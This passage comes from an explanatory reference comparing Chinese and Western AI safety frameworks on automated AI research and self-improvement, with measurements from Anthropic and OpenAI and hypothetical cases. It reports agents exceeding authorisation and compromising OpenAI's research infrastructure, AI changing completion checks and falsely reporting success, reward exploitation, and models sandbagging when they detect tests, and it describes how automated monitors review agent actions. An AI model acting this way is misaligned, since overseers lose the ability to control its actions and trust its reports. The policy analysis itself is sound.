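METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such policies by about the end of 2025. None of them is Chinese, though the list does include companies from outside the West, such as South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had kept the pledge.

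Most of the large Chinese developers made their safety commitments through a domestic agreement. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to CAICT, a government think tank on information technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the wording closely resembled the Seoul commitments, and took this as evidence of a surprising consensus between American and Chinese developers.

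That consensus does not seem to extend to self-improvement. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* summarises the Chinese text as a promise to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and fund safety research. The summary mentions neither self-improvement nor automated research. A short summary can leave things out, but it would probably have included a clause on AI systems building their successors.

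AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek was missing when the alliance restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Its absence probably means little, because the later document appears to have been a work plan for the alliance rather than a new pledge for companies to sign.

Thirteen companies have signed a further set of commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. The alliance's recent work on agents focuses on the cloud providers that host them, and a draft guide from TC260 covers how to install, configure and remove them. These measures protect people who use agents, but they don't address the separate problem of engineers using agents to develop their company's next model.

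### Z.ai's framework for open models

In November 2026 a Chinese company finally put its name to a document that resembles a Western safety framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts the Shanghai framework to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Five of the contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai.

They adopt the red and yellow lines of version 2.0, whose red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They also recommend stricter judgements than a developer of closed models would need. Evaluators should consider what a well-funded group could make a model do by training it further, because a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. A model that is acceptable behind a company's own interface may therefore be too dangerous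 to publish.

Tse and colleagues then leave loss of control out of the risks they discuss, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Yet a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses any red line, including one for loss of control. Oddly, the section on identifying risks gives the developer no reason to look for that danger.

I don't find their reason convincing for self-improvement, though they may be right about the evidence so far. A closed developer can try to keep a model away from its own weights, but once a company has published the weights, any copy of the model with internet access can download them. The copy would still need chips and considerable skill to train a better version, but the developer would have lost one of its main means of control. Anyone could also undo any training that taught the model to ask permission. Tse and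 colleagues say they will add loss of control if new evidence shows that open release increases it.

The consequence they attach to crossing a red line suits released models better than automated research. They mention restrictions on development in general terms, but their table of decisions prescribes only suspending release. A company could therefore comply while using an unreleased model to do most of the work on the next one.

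Z.ai has delayed a release over other dangers. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access in stages. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. However, Z.ai has not promised to follow the framework for every model. Tse and colleagues address their recommendations to developers in general, and the document does not specify who at Z.ai would decide that a model had crossed a threshold.

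The record of the companies most often compared with Western developers is as follows:

| Company | Public commitment or measure | Automated research or self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI Industry Alliance commitments (2024) | Absent from AGORA's summary |
| Alibaba | AI Industry Alliance commitments (2024) | Absent from AGORA's summary |
| Z.ai | Seoul pledge (2024), open-weight framework with Concordia AI (2026) | Covered at most through the Shanghai red lines on loss of control |
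| Moonshot | Curbs on cyberattacks by its Kimi models (2026) | No framework on METR's list |
| MiniMax | No framework on METR's list | No threshold in METR's or the Future of Life Institute's surveys |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies with publishing or updating fuller frameworks, all of them American or British. A company without a published threshold may still do safety work. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from exploiting flaws in their scoring.

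### Research institutes write the frameworks

The Shanghai framework and the Western ones have much the same structure. They define dangerous abilities in advance, test for them, and require stronger safeguards or a halt depending on the results. The main difference is who wrote them. Anthropic can weaken its policy, as it did in February 2026, but while the policy stands, its staff have to apply it to their own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has set a halt for other developers' models, and those developers don't have to follow it.

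The same is true of other Chinese work in the field. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another framework for evaluating frontier risks. The team, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and other research bodies, includes Yi Zeng, the critic of the Beijing red lines.

Research institutes have an advantage in writing thresholds, because they lose no revenue by calling a model dangerous, but they lack the information that matters most for automated research. The Shanghai evaluators can test any model they can obtain, but they cannot see how much of DeepSeek's research is done by AI systems, or how quickly the company develops each new model internally. METR could estimate the acceleration at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Shanghai AI Laboratory may not be fully impartial about self-improvement either, since some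 of its researchers helped write the September 2026 road map towards AI that improves itself without people.

### Why company thresholds are few

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that regulators care most about content and information security. A company therefore has good reason to check whether its chatbot produces forbidden text, but much less reason to measure whether its agents are speeding up the company's research, since regulators are unlikely to ask about that.

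The state's role may also make company thresholds seem unnecessary, since a company might reasonably wait for officials to set the limits. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in a talk published as *AI Policy in China*, describes Chinese policy as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites companies to register for its safety evaluations. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

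The ethics committees come closest to human approval of self-improvement, since a committee could refuse a project to build a system that trains its own successor. But each committee belongs to the company, and a single approval might cover years of work. CAICT doesn't seem to think the existing rules are enough. It wrote in the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025) that industry urgently needs a comprehensive and systematic framework for action on AI safety.

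Western experience also suggests that a strong state doesn't make company frameworks redundant. The Future of Life Institute noted that the five companies published their fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Governments there have been asking developers for these documents. If Chinese regulators did the same, Chinese companies would probably write them, and they already have the Shanghai framework as a model. But the institute judged that the Western frameworks have "weak teeth", so a legal duty to publish one may not produce a firm threshold.

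Another reason is that some Chinese experts do not consider the danger urgent. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. The think tank might rank it differently now that TC260 has described self-improvement as a trend that has already appeared.

Chinese companies that believe they trail the American laboratories can also argue that their models add little risk. Tse and colleagues build this argument into their framework, proposing the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well below them. This makes sense for help with weapons, since a weaker model adds little if a stronger one is already available, but it makes less sense for automated research. A company that lags by a year can still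 run a research loop that its own staff cannot follow, and that loop is no easier to control because an American company has a faster one.

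## How much AI research do AI systems already do, in the West and in China?

Telling whether any company already runs a research loop that its own staff can't follow depends partly on measurement. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures, and they mostly measured themselves. Nearly all of these figures measure how much of the work AI systems do, not how fast models improve.

### Who does the work at Anthropic

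In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude. The figure is probably too low, because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the other lines. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on Anthropic's filing for its share sale.

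These percentages measure how much of the code AI typed. Code that Claude writes from an exact specification and code it writes from a vague complaint both count toward the 80%, though Claude does far more of the thinking when the request is vague.

In September Anthropic published a measure that takes account of this, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds and deploys the solution with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in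 February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and have a third party validate the result. For now, the rise in the index is better evidence than its level, because a rater that scored too high in August probably did so in February as well.

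It is also unclear how much supervision an AL4 task gets. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see at most about one in a million this way. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, but nobody could approve each step at this scale.

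### Good at reaching goals, weaker at choosing them

Anthropic's tests of research skill show a large difference between Claude's ability to pursue a goal and its ability to choose one. The company tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how slow the starting code is. The comparisons between models and with a skilled person are more useful than the 52-fold figure itself.

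In the April 2026 project, agents designed every experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

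Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the researcher's or the model's suggestion was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

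Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments where the person went wrong, so that result doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the company's staff. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore a fair way to compare one model with the next, but a poor way to compare models with people.

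### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is close to what Anthropic means by "leads".

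OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. That is surely right, because an hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a researcher's time.

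The most informative figure is how often people step in. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks, where people may have had to do even more.

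OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and very little of it was high-level planning. This is limited evidence of human control, because planning takes few words. A decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence, so planning would probably be a small share of a human team's writing too. The claim that people still decide what to pursue rests mainly on OpenAI's description of how the company works.

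Agents have taken over some of the help that researchers used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### Why most of the code need not mean twice the pace

Anthropic's various figures for its own speed-up differ enormously:

| Measure | Compared with | Factor |
|---|---|---|
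| Code merged per engineer per day, April to June 2026 | 2024 | 8 |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, July to September 2026 | 2024 | More than 45 |
| Staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4 |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | Working without AI | About 12 |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | Earlier rate | 1.9 |

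Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. The fourfold staff estimate is the median from a poll of 130 people, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The twelvefold staff estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

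Even if all the figures were accurate, they could differ this much because research has parts that don't speed up. Take a project that needs ten weeks, and suppose that AI agents make the coding ten times as fast:

| Stage | Weeks before | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3 | 0.3 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 4 | 4 |
| Reading results and deciding what to do next | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7.3 |

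The project is now about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the agents wrote the code instantly, it would take seven weeks. To finish in five, the team would have to spend less time waiting or deciding. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

The same reasoning suggests how the twelvefold and 1.9-fold figures could both be true. If AI makes one part of research twelve times as fast and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole becomes 1.9 times as fast when that part originally took about half the time. This estimate is rough because faster coding also lets people run more experiments side by side, and a benchmark score doesn't measure finished projects.

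Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic study which found that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approval. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

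Anthropic itself replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. If people only choose directions, each of them can steer much more work than before, so the pace would rise even if Claude never learned to choose well. This is plausible, but it requires people to choose directions fast enough to keep the agents busy, and the agents' idle time suggests that they don't.

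Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated research in practice. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, and ask whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic has begun to publish the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety work. In one week of July 2026, this was about 6% overall and about 12% in the research that AI systems carried out. The company considers both figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

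### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's study of autumn 2026 is the most thorough outside check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and read internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

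Its main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and AI systems are strongest at these because the goal is fixed.

The table's figure of 1.9 is METR's best estimate from the benchmark scores, but other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent speed-up an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with other developers misleading.

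METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it is responsible for a factor of about 1.7. That would be less than a doubling, but it is probably enough for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

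It is harder to tell whether the loop sustains itself. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single increase in steepness means a faster but steady pace, whereas a loop in which every model speeds up the next would keep making the line steeper. One year of data with such wide uncertainty can hardly distinguish the two. Two of METR's findings favour the loop. The part of the speed-up due to AI was growing over time, although other factors had probably influenced the start of the speed-up, and METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would significantly slow progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the second finding.

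Published estimates have risen quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists at least 1.5 in the September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a later one, and 1.9 from METR. The last increase came from adding scores for unreleased internal models, so the sequence does not show that the pace itself rose within weeks. From the public models alone, one could still argue that nothing had changed except for a jump at Mythos.

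The evidence changed some minds. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's own account has moved in the same direction. Its August risk report put the speed-up below two, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Its November declaration did not rely on observations of current models, so Anthropic has still not claimed to have observed a sustained doubling.

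### What can be known about Chinese laboratories

The figures so far describe two American companies, and evaluators can't produce similar ones for a Chinese company without the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. Benchmark scores would be a poor substitute. A company that is catching up can improve quickly by adopting published methods or training on the output of stronger models, so a rapid rise in its scores would look like automation even if it hadn't handed any research to AI. Outsiders could also miss real acceleration, since Anthropic's became clear only when METR added models that the company hadn't released.

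Claims that an AI system "evolves itself" need particular care, because an agent can expand its own memory and tools without helping its developer build the next model. The five-stage road map that Chinese researchers published in September is a plan rather than a measurement. Comparing a Chinese claim with Anthropic's 26% requires knowing what the system changed, who set the goal, who checked the result and whether the gain carried over to a successor. Epoch AI's scale would suit this comparison because it does not depend on an American company's methods.

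Chinese companies now have to set up ethics committees, which on paper would review automated research projects in advance, though not necessarily each step an agent takes. An official who wanted to slow automated research would also have to argue against innovation and development, the first priority in TC260's framework.

### What made the companies stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, and neither did so because a model had reached a threshold on self-improvement.

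On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power OpenAI allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

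The next restriction came from the threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing power used by models of its class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. Total use of computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The company concluded that discussions of pace should also cover where computing power goes when new controls block one use of it. A rule that restricts only the most dangerous model may slow work with that model while the research around it continues at nearly full speed.

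Anthropic had planned to delay its next model before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. According to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company's 26 October filing already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft, about two weeks before the company declared its threshold met.

Amodei's announcement also included a measure that does limit the use of AI to improve AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

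A 14-day wait limits research only weakly in one respect, because it delays the newest model's contribution while the previous model continues doing capability research. The wait would matter more if the cycle became very short. In the earlier example, where each model halves the work on the next, the fifth takes under three weeks to build, so two more weeks would be a large addition.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay because they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. It still believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has no such backing, and an outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to know whether its staff had kept to it.

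## Would the three kinds of text prohibit the same behaviour?

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold on automated research, and it continued the research, as its policy allows. No official has the job of applying the scientists' Beijing clause or TC260's preface to that work. Even if one did, a single real case wouldn't show much about whether the texts prohibit the same behaviour, because high speed, thin supervision and skilled models tend to occur together in a laboratory. Hypothetical cases can vary these factors separately.

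### The parts of each text

| | Scientists' clause | Western developers' thresholds | Chinese official documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the rule off | An ability or an act, depending on how one reads "be able to" | An ability or a speed | An agent's unauthorised act; a speed and a state of mind appear only in warnings |
| Part played by human approval | Together with "assistance", it makes self-improvement permissible | None in reaching the line; company leaders approve what follows | A check on risky operations by agents |
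| Consequence | None in the clause; the signatories wanted governments to prevent the development and use of such systems | OpenAI: stricter security, then a halt until safeguards exist. Anthropic: more monitoring and reporting | Vigilance about speed; detection, blocking and recovery when agents misbehave |
| Who is bound | Nobody; the signatories addressed it to governments | The company that wrote the threshold | Nobody under TC260's framework; the 2026 policy on agents gives developers duties |
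| Who judges | National regulators and an international audit, if governments set them up | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders | Companies first, then third parties and regulators, in the system that officials have described |

OpenAI and TC260 express similar concerns about speed, but only OpenAI adds a numerical threshold and an instruction to halt. OpenAI justifies its Critical level by the risk that a major acceleration could bring new capabilities and dangers, including dangers to human control of the AI system, faster than its oversight can identify and deal with them. TC260 asks in its preface whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

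The three kinds of text treat human approval differently. In the clause, approval is an exception that lets a company continue if it has also helped. Under the developers' thresholds, a model reaches the line whether or not anyone approved the work. The Chinese guidance uses approval as a check on particular operations. OhmyNews compares TC260's rules for agents to the way an organisation manages its staff, from hiring to departure.

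Chinese officials also use a term that sounds like a red line. TC260's first principle is to hold to the *anquan dixian*, or safety bottom line, and to take timely measures against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The foreign ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun used the same term the day after the framework came out, according to ETV Bharat. This bottom line consists of harms to avoid, but a laboratory couldn't tell from it which conduct would lead to them. In the introduction to its principles, TC260 also promises to study what norms people could agree on for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests the committee thinks an agreed rule has yet to be written.

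### How to read a clause with several meanings

The clause is ambiguous on so many points that each case needs two verdicts. On the strictest reading, the system must lack the skill to improve itself alone, and any gain counts as improvement. This reading also requires people to approve each generation and do a real share of the work, and whoever approves must be responsible for the system.

A loose reader takes the opposite view on each point. Only an act that brings a substantial gain breaks the rule. Either human approval or human help satisfies the rule, one approval can cover a whole programme, and any person can give that approval. Most readers would probably fall between the two.

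The verdicts for the developers are based on OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2026 policy. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, much of which dates to 2023 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the verdicts for OpenAI may change. The verdicts for China are based on version 3.0 of TC260's framework and the joint policy on agents, plus the two earlier frameworks where self-awareness is at issue.

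All the verdicts are this reference's own reading.

### Cases 1 and 2: AI writes the code, then leads the projects

In case 1, AI writes most of the code for the next model and people approve it. Anthropic passed this point some time ago. People still set the tasks, run experiments and decide what to do with the results, so they both approve and help, and the clause permits this on either reading. A strict reader would also ask whether the model could do this work without people. It probably couldn't while models remain poor at choosing which experiments are worth running.

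OpenAI's High level might apply if the model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. The company would then have to tighten security. TC260's preface arguably describes this situation already, but calls only for vigilance.

It would be strange if any text forbade case 1. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, according to Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*. A simple ban on recursive self-improvement, under its looser definitions, would therefore shut down most of the industry.

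Case 2 is harder because AI now leads whole projects from a general instruction while a person supervises, and the strict reader has to decide whether supervising counts as assistance. A supervisor who reads the plan, spots a bad idea and redirects the agents has surely helped, but one who watches a screen for three weeks without doing anything has at most approved the work.

The strict reading of "be able to" causes more trouble here. 天极网's *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, a Chinese technology site's account of Anthropic's warning, describes three stages: AI assists research, then AI runs experiments while people review key points, then AI improves itself with nobody involved. By this account, moving from the second stage to the third requires only further work on existing abilities and on the infrastructure that lets AI run unattended, not a breakthrough. If that is right, a developer in case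 2 can't be sure that its model lacks the forbidden ability, because it may just not have let the model try.

OpenAI's High level probably applies, and Anthropic's threshold applies if the pace doubles or the company expects it to, though neither threshold concerns leading projects as such. China's guidance on agents would have a person approve high-risk operations, and the projects could otherwise continue.

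### Case 3: one approval for a year

Suppose people approve a year-long run in which agents train one successor after another, and nobody reviews anything until the year is over. A strict reader would call this a breach on more than one count, because people neither approve each generation nor do any of the work, while a loose reader would say it complies because somebody explicitly approved the run.

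In the worked example at the start of this reference, each model halves the work on the next. If people give the year's approval on the day the first model is ready and decide nothing after that, every later generation arrives within ten months, before the approval expires. The example is extreme, but it shows that a time limit is a poor way to constrain a process that is speeding up.

OpenAI's Critical level would not cover case 3 if the agents were merely competent and trained successors at the ordinary speed, even with nobody watching. The company describes that level as fully automated AI research, but its definition is narrower.

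OpenAI's newer guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would do better. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A successor would normally need such training, so this requirement would interrupt the year's work. But the guidelines are early, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

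The run might meet Anthropic's test of replacing its whole research staff at competitive cost. If it did, Anthropic's plan to record critical development work and search the records for threats would restore some of the missing review, though AI would do much of the searching.

Whether the Chinese policy on agents prohibits the behaviour depends on what the user's "final say" means. Being able to stop the run later gives the user little control if nobody is watching. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, a legal commentary, argues that most current frameworks assume a person who can observe, evaluate and intervene. It notes that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until another AI company, one of the targets, began tracking it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the days-long attack, but it did not know that it needed to.

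### Case 4: an unauthorised change and a small gain

Suppose an agent, without permission, gives itself a new search tool or rewrites the notes it keeps between sessions, and becomes slightly better at its job. Under a strict reading, this is a breach because nobody approved or helped with the improvement, however small. Under a loose reading, it is allowed, but only because the gain is small.

Ma Xingjun, who works at Fudan University on what he calls safe recursive self-improvement, has found that AI sometimes changes the measure that decides whether a task is finished, then reports the task as finished. He is interviewed in ScienceNet's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026). Such an agent has altered its surroundings without permission but hasn't improved at anything. Read strictly, the clause would therefore not prohibit it, though it would prohibit the harmless agent with a better search tool.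 The separate red line on deception probably wouldn't cover this agent either, since it concerns misleading people about whether a system might cross the other lines.

Case 4 falls far below every threshold. OpenAI's framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also has a secondary category for models that undermine their safeguards, and OpenAI's safeguards must hold up against that behaviour if the model is already at High or Critical in any area. Astra is at Critical in cybersecurity, so the category could apply if Astra tampered with its monitoring, but a better search tool wouldn't count.

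Here the companies have acted more strictly than their thresholds require. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down and rebuilt its training service after agents acted without authorisation, though on a far larger scale than a rewritten note. OpenAI treated the incident as a failure of security and alignment, and did not invoke any self-improvement level.

The Chinese documents cover case 4 most directly. TC260's clause on unauthorised access and its warning about agents that call tools beyond their authority both apply whether or not the agent gains anything. In the television interview carried by Hangzhou Net, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said agents are getting attention because their actions in virtual space now affect the physical world. On that view, the harm comes from what the agent did with its access. Under the joint policy, developers should detect such behaviour, block it and recover from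 it.

If the agent only rewrote notes it already had permission to rewrite, TC260's clause on unauthorised access wouldn't apply, and the answer would depend on whether the notes were accurate.

### Case 5: five times the pace, with approval at every step

Case 5 has the opposite problem. A responsible person has signed off on every step and no agent has exceeded its permissions, but new models arrive five times as fast as before.

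Read loosely, the clause does not prohibit this. Read strictly, it doesn't either, provided that people also do a real share of the work and the models still need them. Both conditions look doubtful at that speed. In the worked example the normal cycle is twelve months, so a fivefold pace leaves 2.4 months for each generation. If people still take two months to decide, AI has about twelve days to build the model.

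People would have two months to study twelve days' work, but those twelve days contain as much progress as a year used to. Ma notes that when code becomes very complex and reports too long, people can't review them and have to ask the AI, then judge whether to trust its answer. Mint reports that OpenAI described a similar danger in its September post, that people may be "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Every approval would still be explicit, even if the people giving it didn't understand the research.

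OpenAI's threshold applies if AI caused the speed-up, and the company must halt after several months at this pace. Anthropic's threshold would have applied much earlier but led only to monitoring.

The preface to TC260's framework describes this worry almost exactly, but no provision in the framework would require a regulator to object if a Chinese company in case 5 had a complete set of approvals. The regulator might be able to object under the safety bottom line, but would have to argue that speed alone endangered human survival.

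### Case 6: a model that seems self-aware

A model might talk convincingly about its own existence and its wish to continue without changing itself, training anything or gaining any skill. The Beijing clause would not cover this on any reading, as long as the model also cannot improve itself.

The developers' frameworks have no threshold for self-awareness either. OpenAI leaves it out because it tracks only dangers it can measure. The company does care about a practical kind of awareness, since a model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose. OpenAI then has to find a test the model can't undermine this way, or assume the model is as capable as the highest plausible estimate.

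Only the Chinese frameworks of 2024 and 2025 mention self-awareness by name, and they attach no consequences to it. A developer could build the model in case 6 and release it, subject to the ordinary rules on chatbots.

### Case 7: one person and a downloaded model

Someone could download an open-weight model, rent a few chips and tell an AI system to improve the model. If the system is tuning a copy of itself, the clause applies, even if the system is weak. If a strong commercial model is tuning a much weaker downloaded one, the clause may not apply, because it covers new systems only if their abilities are similar to or greater than those of the first system.

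On a loose reading, the person's permission is enough, but a strict reading requires approval from somebody responsible for the system, and it is hard to say who that would be once the weights are public. The scientists' proposed register of training runs would probably not include a run this small.

No developer's threshold binds a person who downloads an open model and uses AI to tune it at home. The company had already decided to publish the weights, and it can't stop what the person does with them. TC260's framework recognises that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer can't repair every copy. It assigns responsibilities to users as well as developers, but it doesn't ask users to refrain from tuning models with AI.

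### The verdicts side by side

| Case | Clause, strict reading | Clause, loose reading | Western thresholds | Chinese official documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI writes most code, people approve it | Allowed | Allowed | Stricter security at most | Allowed, with vigilance |
| 2. AI leads projects under supervision | Doubtful | Allowed | Stricter security (OpenAI); monitoring if the pace doubles (Anthropic) | Allowed, with approval for risky operations |
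| 3. One approval for a year of successors | Forbidden | Allowed | Halt only if the agents are superhuman or very fast (OpenAI); probably monitoring (Anthropic) | Unclear |
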